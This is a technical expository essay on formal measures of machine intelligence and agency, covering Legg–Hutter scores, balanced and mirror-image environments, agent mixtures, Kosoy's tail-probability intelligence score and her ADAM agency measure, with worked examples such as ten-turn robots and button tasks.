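One example has three cells with a button under each. One cell holds a white ball, one holds a black ball and one is empty, and pressing the buttons under them gives rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Four arrangements are equally likely: white–empty–black, white–black–empty, empty–white–black and empty–black–white. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, because the white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is. Always pressing the second button or always pressing the third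 averages −1/4, because each of those cells has the white ball a quarter of the time and the black ball half the time. A robot that presses at random averages (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4)/3 = 0, and one that looks for the white ball averages 1.

(A reward of zero needn't feel like nothing to the animal in the test. For an ape, they suggest no fruit for a reward near −1, one piece for a reward near 0 and two pieces for a reward near 1.)

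To avoid wasting time on rounds that can't distinguish between agents, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also require that the agent can always affect its future rewards. This excludes Leike and Hutter's trap, but a slightly modified version meets the requirement. Suppose there are two actions. If the agent starts with AIXI's first action, all later rewards are −1 or −0.99, depending on what it does. If it starts with the other, they are 0.99 or 1. Random play starts each way half the time, so its expected reward is 0, and later actions always affect rewards slightly. AIXI would still do terribly if this environment had most of the weight. Using balanced environments sets random play's expected score at zero, but we still have to choose which environments to use.

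### Which agents score zero

The robot that always presses the first button is as blind as the random one, but it averages 1/2. Alexander and Hutter remove this kind of luck by pairing each environment with a mirror image in which every reward becomes a punishment of the same size, and vice versa. In the ball environment's mirror image, the black ball gives 1 and the white ball gives −1. The table shows average rewards over a long run.

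| Robot | White ball pays | Black ball pays | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always presses the first button | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Always presses under the white ball | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tries white, then keeps to the colour that gives rewards | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tries white, then keeps to the colour that gives punishments | about −1 | −1 | about −1 |

For the cancellation to work, an environment and its mirror image must have the same complexity. Alexander and Hutter ensure this by altering the universal machine so that every program starts with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. With NEG, the machine reverses the sign of every reward. Changing the keyword therefore turns an environment's program into a program of the same length for its mirror image.

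They also define an opposite for each agent, which responds to a reward as the agent would respond to a punishment of the same size, and vice versa. In the table, the two robots that learn which colour to press are opposites. The opposite's score in the mirror image is minus the agent's score in the original environment, so when both environments have equal weights, the opposite's overall score is minus the agent's.

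An agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards is its own opposite, so its score must equal its own negative, which means the score is zero. This applies to random agents, agents that repeat one action forever, and any agent that uses its observations but ignores its rewards. An agent scores below zero if it collects more punishment than reward over all the environments.

A negative score can take a lot of skill. Alexander and Hutter compare it with getting every answer wrong on a true–false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. We might assume that the wrong answers were deliberate, which amounts to dropping the minus sign. They consider both the signed score and its absolute value valid. The signed score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme.

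### Nine right turns

In the ten-turn example, an agent that makes nine right turns has a utility of 9. Random play averages 5 and the maximum is 10. The agent therefore gets (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8 of the possible gain over random play. We get the same number from a balanced environment that gives 1 for each right turn and −1 for each left turn, since (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. (The score of 0.5 for ten right turns in the previous section used the gap between the best and worst outcomes as its unit. On that scale, nine right turns score 0.4.)

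This kind of score depends on the size of the utility differences. Suppose ten right turns are worth 100 instead of 10 and all other utilities stay the same. The order of the 1,024 strings doesn't change, and the random average rises only to about 5.09. But the agent with nine right turns now gets 3.91 out of a possible 94.91, or 0.04. A rank score such as levin's C-score gives the agent 6.5 bits in both cases.

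Alex Mennen's two agents had equal C-scores, but their difference scores are far apart. The agent that took 0.9 when the available outcomes were 0, 0.9 and 1 scores 0.73, meaning it got 73% of the possible gain over a random choice. The agent that took 0.1 when the outcomes were 0, 0.1 and 1 scores −0.42, because a random choice would have averaged 0.37. The difference score is more sensible than the C-score here if the utilities are right, but it isn't defined if we only know the order of the outcomes.

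To express a gain as a share of the possible gain, we need the value of the best policy, which is rarely available outside small examples. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's average reward doesn't need that value because its unit is the size of the rewards, but a score of 0.8 might be nearly perfect play in one environment and mediocre in another.

### Mixing agents

In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) study mixtures of agents. A mixture picks one of several agents at the start, with fixed probabilities, and that agent makes all the choices from then on. They prove that the mixture's Legg–Hutter score is the mean of its members' scores, weighted by those probabilities. The proof works for any measure that adds up expected rewards over environments with fixed weights.

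A mixture of policies draws one policy at the start and keeps it, and drawing only once affects the score. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if an agent makes the same choice, left or right, on all ten turns. "Always left" and "always right" both get 1, and so does an even mixture of them. An agent that picks left or right at random on each turn has only a 2 in 1,024 chance of getting the reward.

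Formally, a policy's actions depend only on the history, so it can't store the result of a random draw. Alexander and colleagues solve this by weighting the mixture's members according to how likely each would have been to produce the mixture's past actions. For example, the even mixture of "always left" and "always right" makes its first move at random. If that move is right, "always left" gets zero weight, and the mixture goes right on the other nine turns.

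Under this rule, the probability of each history is the weighted mean of its probabilities under the members. Expected reward is the sum of each history's probability times its reward, so the mixture's expected reward is the weighted mean of the members' expected rewards. The same holds after summing over environments with fixed weights, subtracting the random average and dividing by the possible gain. On the scale where nine right turns score 0.8, ten score 1 and none score −1, so an even mixture of ten right turns and none scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

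An even mixture of two policies scores the average of their scores, so agents can't gain by randomising. If a policy randomises somewhere, we can write it as an even mixture of two slightly different policies, and at least one of them must score at least as high. Averaging also gives a shorter proof of Alexander and Hutter's symmetry, which says that an agent's score is the negative of its opposite's. The even mixture of an agent and its opposite is its own opposite. If all agents that are their own opposites score zero, the agent's score and its opposite's must average zero.

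The logarithm of a rank doesn't average this way. On the C-score applied to policies, ten right turns score 10 bits and no right turns score 0, for a mean of 5 bits. An even mixture of the two has an expected utility of 5, the same as the coin-flipper, so it also scores only 0.7 bits. A mixture can also score far above the mean. An agent that makes nine right turns 99% of the time and ten right turns 1% of the time has an expected utility of 9.01. Only the all-right string reaches that, so the agent scores the full 10 bits, while the weighted mean of its members' scores is 6.6. Its difference score is 0.802, compared with 0.8 for nine right turns.

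Expected utility is the quantity that averages. A rank score counts the random policies at or above a given expected utility, and that count falls unevenly as the level rises. It drops from 11 strings to one between 9 and 9.01, then stays at one up to 10. The logarithm stretches the differences at the top, where few strings are left. Vanessa Kosoy's intelligence score is also based on a rank and has the same property.

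### When the agent wants something else

All the reward scores assume that the agent is trying to get the reward. Legg and Hutter accept that this fixes the agent's goal, but they don't think it's much of a restriction, because an environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. They compare this with training an animal. The animal may only want treats, but we can teach it many tricks by choosing when to give them.

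This score measures intelligence only if the agent wants the reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded for right turns but prefers left turns, and makes nine left turns out of ten. It is as good at getting what it wants as an agent that prefers right turns and makes nine of them, but it scores (1 − 5)/5 = −0.8. Taking the absolute value would give both agents 0.8. Alexander and Hutter note that this would fit better with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. But the absolute value allows for only one other goal, the opposite of the reward. An agent that wants to alternate between left and right, and does so perfectly, still scores zero because it makes five right turns.

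The symmetric measure has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a chess program plays to win and ignores rewards. It earns rewards in environments that reward winning and equal punishments in their mirror images, which reward losing. Its total score is zero, the same as that of a program that makes random moves, even if it could beat every human player. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether an agent is incapable or is capable but has another goal, unless we know the goal or have a measure that searches for it.

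## Kosoy's measure: the share of random policies that do as well

If we know what an agent wants, we can ask how rarely a random policy would serve that goal as well as the agent does. Vanessa Kosoy's intelligence score puts a number on this. For an agent with policy π*,

g = −log₂ Pr[EU(π) ≥ EU(π*)],

where π is a random policy from the baseline ξ, and both expected utilities use the same environment prior ζ and utility function U. The probability in the formula is the tail probability, p. If one random policy in eight does at least as well as the agent, then p = 1/8 and g = 3 bits.

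For the robot at the fork, the baseline is the four possible lamp tables. Turning towards the lamp scores 2 bits, because only one of the four tables reaches that policy's expected utility of 0.875. Always turning left scores 1 bit, always turning right scores 0.4 bits, and turning away from the lamp scores 0 bits.

In the ten-turn example, agents that make eight, nine and ten right turns have tail probabilities of 56/1,024, 11/1,024 and 1/1,024, and they score 4.19, 6.54 and 10 bits. The formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the same numbers, because without chance, ranking policies is equivalent to ranking the outcomes they lead to.

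The measure counts policies that do at least as well as the agent. If it counted only policies that do strictly better, the best string would have a tail probability of 0 and an infinite score. *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's plan for an AI that identifies its user and pursues the user's goals, gives the right formula but reverses the direction, describing p as the probability that a random policy has worse utility. On that reading, nine right turns would score 0.016 bits, and an agent with no right turns would get an infinite score.

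### An agent inside the world

Kosoy and Appel's full version, Definition 1.6 of infra-Bayesian physicalism, treats the agent as a program that runs somewhere in the universe:

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ)], with π drawn from ξ.

Here G is the agent's program, ⌜G⌝ is its source code, and G* is the policy the program actually follows. L is a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, so lower is better and "at least as good" becomes ≤. L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) is the expected loss if the program with that source code followed π. If we use base-2 logarithms and read losses as negative utilities, this looks just like the simple formula, except that we work out the expected losses differently.

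The simple version separates the agent from its environment, and every hypothesis in ζ describes the world in terms of the agent's actions and observations. In Filan's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains the problem with this. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, not what a particular camera will record. To turn them into a hypothesis for the agent, we have to add very complicated rules that translate between the two. A simplicity prior then gives too much weight to strange hypotheses. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics plus the translation rules, because "all black" is very simple to describe in terms of pixels. In terms of particles, it's a complicated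 event in one small corner of the universe, so a physicist wouldn't expect the laws of physics to depend on it.

This could distort the intelligence score. If ζ gave such hypotheses enough weight, an agent that kept acting sensibly under the towel could rank below random policies that happened to suit the new physics.

In the physicalist version, each hypothesis describes the whole universe from the outside. The agent knows its own source code and looks for the places where the universe runs that code. It should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. A universe that never runs the code adds the same loss to every policy, so the agent can mostly ignore it.

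We therefore need a way to tell whether a universe runs a given program. *PreDCA* gives the example of a program that tests whether a number is prime. The program returns "true" for 2^82,589,933 − 1. If the world would look different had it returned "false", then something in the world is running the program on that number.

Whether the universe is running a program can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The probabilities in the two cases overlap by 0.3 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for an unlit one, which adds up to 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe isn't running the program can be as high as this total overlap, but no higher. So the program runs with a probability of at least 0.6.

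The test requires us to leave the program's output open. If we're certain that 2 + 2 is 4, we can't work out how the world would look if it were 5. Kosoy's solution is infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. We don't say how likely each distribution is, and we judge a policy by its expected loss under the worst of them. A hypothesis can then make a claim about one part of the world and leave the rest open. In one example from the interview, the agent has a theory about the even-numbered bits in a sequence and none about the odd-numbered ones.

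Judging policies by their worst case can change their scores. Suppose the robot at the fork has no probabilities for its two environments, only a set that contains both. Turning towards the lamp has a worst case of 1/2, when the food is always on the left, and always turning left also has a worst case of 1/2. The other two tables have worst cases of 0. Two of the four tables now do at least as well as turning towards the lamp, so that policy scores 1 bit instead of 2.

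### Imagining a different policy

To compute the loss for π, we have to imagine that the program follows π instead of its own policy. Somebody might run the program on a history that never took place, for instance in a simulation that starts with false memories. Kosoy and Appel don't hold the agent responsible for what it does there, because they argue that an agent can't learn anything unless it can trust its memory. So we don't have to suppose that the program's output matches π on every possible history.

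In their definition, the program has to match π only after histories that it could remember. The universe must have run the program at every earlier step, and the program must have chosen the actions in the record. For example, a program that always turns right can't have a real memory of turning left, so it doesn't have to match π after a history that includes a left turn. If the agent has used a computer, the computer's answers must also be correct. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the theory tentative. Their one result in its favour is that the evaluation of a policy doesn't depend on how the policy would respond to actions it would never have taken.

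The loss can also depend on the source code, which allows for selfish goals. Unlike "maximise Alice's happiness", the goal "maximise my own happiness" is different for each program.

The original theory can't handle every goal. It can be used to show that the universe must be running a program, but not to rule one out, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal more computation. If an agent wants some computation not to happen, in the worst case it happens anyway, so a policy that prevents it gets little or no credit. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Being in neither must be its worst outcome and being in both must be its best, so it can't wish that it had never seen the red room.

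By the same rule, nothing can be worse than the destruction of the universe, although people can easily imagine worse things. When a reader asked how the theory could then describe human beings, Kosoy replied that she didn't know. A later revision of the theory removes the requirement. The simple version of the score never had it, because U can be any function of the history.

### The baseline sets the scale

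The agent with nine right turns scores 6.54 bits because a uniform baseline goes right half the time. If random policies went right 80% of the time at each fork, they would make at least nine right turns with probability 0.376, and the agent's score would fall to 1.4 bits. If they went right only 20% of the time, its score would rise to 17.9 bits.

| Right turns | Baseline goes right 20% of the time | 50% | 80% |
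|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.6 bits | 4.19 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 9 | 17.9 bits | 6.54 bits | 1.41 bits |
| 10 | 23.2 bits | 10 bits | 3.22 bits |

The order of the agents is the same in every column, and no baseline could reverse it. If agent A has a higher expected utility than agent B, every policy that does as well as A also does as well as B, so A's tail probability can't be the larger one. The baseline affects only the size of the gaps. It can close a gap completely if it never produces a policy between the two agents. (This holds for the simple version. In the physicalist version, two programs may run in different places and have different effects, so each has its own ranking of policies.)

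If we use a simplicity prior as the baseline, we also have to choose a universal machine for it. If switching machines changes description complexities by at most c bits, g also changes by at most about c bits, because the tail probability is a sum of the policies' weights. Switching the machine for the environment prior can distort the measure more, because that changes the expected utilities themselves. The trap that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI also works here, since an agent that enters it would drop from the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

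A simplicity baseline also limits how high the score can go. The agent's own policy is always among those that do at least as well as the agent, so the tail probability can't be smaller than that policy's weight. This weight is about 2^(−K), where K is the policy's description complexity in bits, so the agent's score can't be much higher than K. If a simpler policy does as well, such as the program that always says 9 in the number game, the limit is even lower. A high score on this baseline therefore means that no short program would do as well.

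Kosoy and Appel point out that this rules out a physicalist counterpart of AIXI with an infinite score. They do expect a version of the theory with no time limit to allow programs with arbitrarily high finite scores. Such a program would read its own source code, search policies by brute force and stop at one whose loss is within some tiny margin of the lowest possible. A smaller margin can give a higher score, but the program has to specify the margin in its code, and its score can't be much higher than its length.

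This program would need an absurd amount of computing time, which Definition 1.6 ignores. Its existence also means that a fairly short program can do nearly as well as any agent we could ever build, if computing time is unlimited. Kosoy has suggested a baseline that takes running time and memory into account as well as length. It uses the logarithm of the time, so a program that finds an n-bit answer by brute force is rated about as complex as one that simply contains the answer.

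### Changing the utility function

Since g depends only on how policies rank, it stays the same if we multiply U by a positive number and add a constant.

Without uncertainty, each policy leads to one outcome, so changing the utilities doesn't affect g as long as the outcomes stay in the same order. With uncertainty, such a change can affect g. In the umbrella example, if the baseline picks between the walker's two options at random, taking the umbrella scores 1 bit with her first set of utilities but 0 with the second, which keeps the outcomes in the same order but makes leaving the umbrella the better choice.

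An agent with a constant utility function also scores 0, because every policy does equally well. The same happens if the agent has no influence on the outcome. But an agent that cares very little about the outcome can still score well above 0. Suppose U is 7 plus a billionth for each right turn. This is the original utility function with a different zero and unit, so ten right turns still score 10 bits. If we shrink the billionth towards zero, the score stays at 10 bits until U becomes constant, then drops to 0. Any measure that ignores the zero and unit of the utility scale has a jump like this, unless it gives ten right turns the same score as a constant utility function.

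### How often chance gets a high score

A policy drawn from the baseline scores k bits or more with probability at most 2^−k. The proof uses the policy with the lowest expected utility among those that score at least k bits. (With infinitely many policies there may be no lowest one, but we can choose one as close to the lower limit as we like.) By the definition of the score, a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well as this one with probability at most 2^−k. Every policy that scores at least k bits does at least as well as this one, so the probability of drawing one of them is also at most 2^−k.

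In the ten-turn example, the chance that a random string scores at least 4 bits is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, and the bound is 6.25%. For 10 bits, both are 1/1,024. The bound also implies that a random policy scores at most 1.44 bits on average, whatever the task.

If we try many random policies and keep the best, we should expect a higher score than if we try only one. The chance that at least one of a thousand random policies reaches 20 bits is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Doubling the number of policies raises the best score we should expect by about one bit. Natural selection and machine learning also try many policies and keep the good ones, but they build on earlier successes, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

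The bound holds only if we choose U before we look at what the policy does. If we choose U afterwards to suit the behaviour, even a random string can score 10 bits. This matters when we use the score as evidence about an agent's goals.

### Several tasks, and longer ones

Suppose an agent has two tasks that don't affect each other, its total utility is the sum of its utilities on the two, and the baseline draws a random policy for each task independently. Then the agent's score for both together is at most the sum of its separate scores. Any pair of random policies that does at least as well as the agent on each task also does at least as well in total. The joint tail probability is therefore at least p₁ × p₂, and taking negative logarithms gives g ≤ g₁ + g₂.

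The joint score is often lower than the sum of the separate scores, because a pair of random policies can make up for a poor result on one task with a good result on the other. Suppose we split the ten turns into two tasks of five. An agent that makes four right turns in each task scores 2.4 bits on each, for a sum of 4.8, but its joint score is 4.19. An agent that makes five right turns in the first task and three in the second scores 5 bits and 1 bit, and its joint score is also 4.19. The joint score can be lower than the score on one of the tasks. An agent that makes five right turns and then five left turns scores 5 bits on the first task and 0 bits on the second, but its joint score is 0.7 bits.

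The draws must be independent. Suppose there are only two turns, and the baseline goes right then left half the time, and left then right the other half. An agent that goes right twice scores 1 bit on each turn, but its joint score is infinite because no policy in the baseline matches its total.

Repeating the same kind of choice raises g, as it does the C-score. With the uniform baseline, getting 9 turns out of 10 right scores 6.5 bits, 90 out of 100 scores 55.9, and 900 out of 1,000 scores about 535. Per turn, that is 0.65, 0.56 and 0.54 bits, approaching a limit of 0.53. Of the 2^n strings of n turns, roughly 2^(0.469n) are at least 90% right, where 0.469 is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1. Their share of all the strings is therefore about 2^(−0.531n), which gives the limit of 0.53 bits per turn.

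If the agent is right a fraction q of the time and the baseline a smaller fraction r, the long-run growth in bits per choice is

q log₂(q/r) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

This rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a single choice by the agent and a single choice by the baseline. With q = 0.9 and r = 0.8, it is 0.053, a tenth of the rate against a baseline that goes right half the time. When q is less than r, the agent does worse than the average random policy, and its score shrinks towards 0 as the number of turns grows.

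A large score can come from a long task as well as from good choices. An agent that chooses correctly only 60% of the time gains about 0.03 bits per choice in the long run, but after 1,000 choices it has about 33 bits. A perfect agent has 10 bits after ten choices. Dividing by the number of choices gives about 0.03 bits per choice for the first agent and 1 for the second. This works here because every fork is alike. In chess, some moves can matter far more than others, so it isn't clear what we should divide by.

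### Small gains, tacos and staples

Like the C-score, g ignores the size of utility differences, so an agent can score many more bits for a negligible gain. Suppose finishing a job is worth 100, and entering a particular 40-bit code is worth another 0.01. One agent only finishes the job, and another does both. If random policies pick the code uniformly, only one in 2⁴⁰ of those that finish the job also gets the code right. The second agent therefore scores 40 bits more than the first, although its utility is only 0.01% higher. *How to measure optimisation power* makes the same complaint when discussing dangerous AI, arguing that we need not fear a machine whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human solution but is only very slightly better.

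The complaint is correct, and it applies to any score based on ranks.

Another objection to ranking outcomes doesn't apply to g. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If we rank the outcome among all possible worlds, pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Kosoy's g ranks policies instead. If the baseline presses one of the two buttons at random, choosing the best world scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0.

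For a strong agent, g is as hard to estimate by sampling as the C-score. We also need to know the agent's goal to calculate g. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out that we would be wrong to call a paperclip maximiser stupid because it makes few staples.

Kosoy herself is optimistic that her definition is close to correct, but she says there is room for quibbling over the details.

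## Measuring agency when the goal is unknown

To calculate Kosoy's intelligence score, we have to know the agent's goal, but we often want to find out whether something has a goal before we know what it is. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives two examples. An AI that learns people's values has to recognise people as agents before it knows their values. Evolution or machine learning can also produce an agent by accident, with a goal that nobody chose. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't help here, because it assumes that the goal is a reward the agent observes, which Kosoy considers very restrictive.

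Trying every utility function and keeping the highest score doesn't distinguish between agents, because they all get the same score. In the ten-turn example, suppose an agent goes RRLRLLRRRL. If U counts right turns, the agent scores only 1.4 bits. But another utility function gives 1 to this string and 0 to all the others. Only one string in 1,024 does as well, so the agent now scores 10 bits. This utility function is contrived, meaning it rewards exactly the behaviour the agent shows. Each of the 1,024 strings has one, so every agent scores 10 bits.

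We get the same problem if we can choose any environment prior. Suppose U is sensible and assigns 1 to surviving and 0 to dying. A prior could assign probability 1 to a bomb going off if the agent departs from RRLRLLRRRL, so that the agent survives only by making the turns it made. Armstrong and Mindermann have used this kind of reasoning to argue that we can't infer an agent's utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy thinks we can, provided that we penalize contrived explanations.

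### Charging for the goal

To see how a charge works, suppose we subtract the length of a goal's description from the score the agent gets for that goal. "As many right turns as possible" costs 3 bits, "as many left turns as possible" costs 3, and "as many changes of direction as possible" costs 4. A utility function that names one exact string costs 12 bits, 10 to say which string and 2 to announce that a string follows. (We have to invent these prices, because real description complexities mean little for strings this short.)

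| Agent | Right turns | Left turns | Changes | Its exact string | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRRRRRRRRR | 7.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 | 7.0 |
| RLRLRLRLRL | −2.3 | −2.3 | 5.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| RRRRRRRRRL | 3.5 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 | 3.5 |
| RRLRLLRRRL | −1.6 | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The contrived utility function still gives every agent 10 bits before the penalty, but its penalty is 12 bits. The alternating agent, which looked no better than random when we counted right turns, now scores 5 bits because it has a simple goal that few strings achieve as well. No goal gives the last agent more bits than the goal's penalty.

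Kosoy's first definition along these lines, goal-directed intelligence, uses real description complexities. A policy π has an agency score of at least s if we can find a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + s.

Here ζ₀ is the simplicity prior over environments, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes using a different prior. The left side measures how hard it is to do as well as the agent, and the right side starts with the penalty for the explanation.

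A contrived utility function contains a full description of the policy, so K(U) is about K(π). Since π does as well as itself, it is one of the policies on the left, and s can't be much above 0. One reader concluded from this that no policy could ever score well. The reader argued that short wrapper code can turn any policy into a utility function and back, so the policy can never be much more complex than the utility function. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived utility function but not of others. A policy scores well if a much simpler utility function also accounts for it.

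### Does computing time have to count?

At first Kosoy thought that no definition based on description complexity alone could work. Describing an agent in terms of its goal saves something only if its policy is much more complex than the goal U and the prior ζ together. But an optimal policy can be described as "the best policy for U and ζ", which takes K(U) + K(ζ) bits plus a constant, so it could never be much more complex than U and ζ together.

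Her solution was to count computing resources too, because the best policy may take few bits to specify but an enormous amount of work to find. She proposed a measure, C, with five parts: the length of the program, the time and memory the policy needs to run, and the time and memory needed for any preparation, such as training. C uses the logarithms of the times, and we can choose how much weight to give each resource.

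She later withdrew the claim that this was necessary. The description "the best policy for U and ζ" gives us a program only if ζ is computable. The simplicity prior ζ₀ is a mixture of all computable environments, but is not itself computable. The definition adds no complexity penalty for using ζ₀, but its best policy may have no program, in which case K(π) is infinite. So the argument that an optimal policy is always about as simple as its explanation fails.

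This first definition also has a loophole. Suppose an agent makes a million random-looking turns. Let U be 1 if a green light comes on after the last turn and 0 otherwise. This U is quick to describe. Let ζ give 99.9% of its weight to an environment where the light comes on only after exactly these turns, and 0.1% to ζ₀. A policy that makes different turns has an expected utility of at most 0.001, so any policy that does as well as the agent has to contain the million turns.

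Hiding the policy in the prior inflates the agent's score here, although Kosoy says that nobody can cheat this way. The penalty D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) depends on how much weight ζ takes away from ζ₀, not on where that weight goes. Since ζ still contains ζ₀ at a thousandth of its full weight, the penalty is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however complicated the green-light environment is. The agent scores nearly a million bits for turns with no apparent purpose. To prevent this, we have to penalize the description length of the prior itself.

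### The 2023 definition

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* does this in its Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. Kosoy writes g for this score too, but here we call it A to keep it apart from the intelligence score:

A(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

M is a universal machine, which defines a simplicity prior over environments, ζ_M. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π, when we calculate expected utility with U and ζ_M. So for each pair of a goal and a prior, we look for the simplest policy that would do as well as the agent and note its complexity. Then we subtract K(U, M), the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M. If U and M have something in common, we pay for it only once. The agency score is the highest result for any pair. (Strictly, it is a supremum, since there may be no best pair.)

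The green-light prior no longer works. A machine whose prior favours that environment so heavily must contain the million turns in some form, because we could recover them by searching for the turns that make the light likely. Describing M therefore takes about a million bits, as many as describing the agent's policy.

ADAM uses the simplest policy that does as well as the agent, not the agent's own policy. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, "telos", which subtracts the complexity of the simplest matching utility function from the complexity of the agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot takes a pointless million-step detour to reach its food. Its behaviour is very complex and its goal is simple, so if a matching utility function only has to make the behaviour optimal, the robot has a lot of telos. Under ADAM, the goal of reaching the food explains almost nothing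 about the detour, because a robot that walks straight to the food does as well.

U can be any computable function that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to an infinite history. "Computable" means that a program can calculate the utility to any desired accuracy after reading a finite part of the history. This excludes some simple goals, such as a utility of 1 if the agent never turns left and 0 otherwise. A left turn may still come after any number of right turns, so no program can confirm that the utility is 1. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader proposed a utility function with this flaw as a counterexample to one of Kosoy's remarks, and Kosoy pointed out that it isn't computable. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because the distant future hardly affects their total.

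### What we know about ADAM

Kosoy lists four properties. AIXI has an infinite agency score, since no computable policy does as well. (This depends on the prior. We saw that some machines make AIXI do nothing forever, and a policy that simple can't score highly.)

A computable policy π scores at most about K(π), because a randomly drawn policy could be π itself, which would do equally well. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

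There are also computable policies with arbitrarily high agency scores that nearly equal their complexity. To construct one, we choose a simple U and M for which no computable policy is optimal. Only finitely many policies have a complexity below a million bits, so one of them does best. We then increase the complexity until some policy beats it, and pick the policy with the highest expected utility at that level. Any policy that does as well as this one is at least as complex, so its agency score is its complexity minus the small complexity of U and M.

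Finally, changing the universal machine used to measure description lengths changes the score by at most a constant. If the switch changes every complexity by at most c bits, each of the score's two terms changes by at most c, and the score by at most 2c. The choice of prior adds no further dependence, because the definition searches over all machines M. Legg and Hutter's score has no such guarantee.

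Kosoy would also like to know how densely the possible scores are spread, that is, how far above n the lowest achievable score of at least n may be. We also don't know how hard it is to calculate agency scores or to produce a policy with a given score when computing resources are limited.

Kosoy also asks whether policies that run on a machine with n internal states can reach scores proportional to n. We can describe such a machine with a table that gives an action and a next state for each state and observation. With 1,000 states, two observations and two actions, the table has 2,000 entries of about 11 bits each, or 22,000 bits in all. In general, the complexity grows at most like n log n, and so does the score.

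One reader thought the true limit was far lower, because a short program could search all the machines up to a given size for the one that serves the goal best and copy it. Kosoy replied that no program can make this comparison, because it involves expected utilities under a simplicity prior. A program could approximate them with stored information about which programs eventually halt, but storing that information would make the program longer.

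The reader had also suggested allowing only utility functions that a program can compare exactly. According to Kosoy, such utility functions depend on only finitely many steps, so their best policy is a finite table and the score has a ceiling. The ten-turn example has this limitation, because even the best string for a given goal takes no more than 10 bits plus a constant to describe.

### Using the tail probability

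Kosoy also considers two variants of ADAM that use the tail probability, written here as p(U, M) because it depends on the goal and the prior. The baseline ξ is a simplicity prior over policies. The variants are

A′(π) = max over U and M of [ log₂(1/p(U, M)) − K(U, M) ]

and

A″(π) = log₂ of the average of 1/p(U, M), with U and M chosen at random from a simplicity prior.

A′ is the intelligence score from the previous section minus a penalty for the goal and the prior. The scores in the table above are a simplified version of A′ with a uniform baseline. A″ averages over all explanations instead of choosing the best one, and it gives contrived explanations little weight.

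A′ can exceed A by at most a constant. Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as the agent has a complexity of 50 bits. The baseline gives this policy a weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the tail probability is at least about 2⁻⁵⁰, and its negative logarithm is at most about 50. The penalty is the same in both measures, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

But A can be larger for a particular goal. Suppose another 2²⁰ policies, each with a complexity of 60 bits, also do as well as the agent. Their total weight is 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, about a thousand times that of the simplest policy. The tail probability is then about 2⁻⁴⁰, so this goal contributes 40 bits to A′ before the charge and 50 bits to A. Nobody knows whether gaps like this remain once we take the maximum over all goals and priors.

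A″ is also at least as large as A′, up to a constant, because its average includes the pair that gives A′ its maximum. That pair has a weight of about 2^(−K(U, M)), so it alone brings the logarithm up to A′. It is not known whether all three measures agree up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers A. She knows that A′ can be arbitrarily high for computable policies, but she does not know whether it can come close to their full complexity.

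### Difficulty as the length of a solution

The first term of ADAM is close to an older measure of task difficulty. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) starts from a test in which people continue sequences of letters. The difficulty of a sequence is the length of the simplest program that generates it, plus a penalty for the program's running time. For example, "a, d, g, j" has a difficulty of 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has a difficulty of 14. In the first experiments, people's success was related to this difficulty and to their IQ test results.

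With sequences, the task and the solution are the same thing, but a very complicated environment can have a very simple solution, such as "always turn left". Hernández-Orallo therefore defines the difficulty of a task as the length of the shortest policy that achieves an acceptable result, such as an expected result of at least 0.9 out of 1. An environment that gives good results whatever the agent does has the lowest difficulty, and one that always gives bad results has infinite difficulty.

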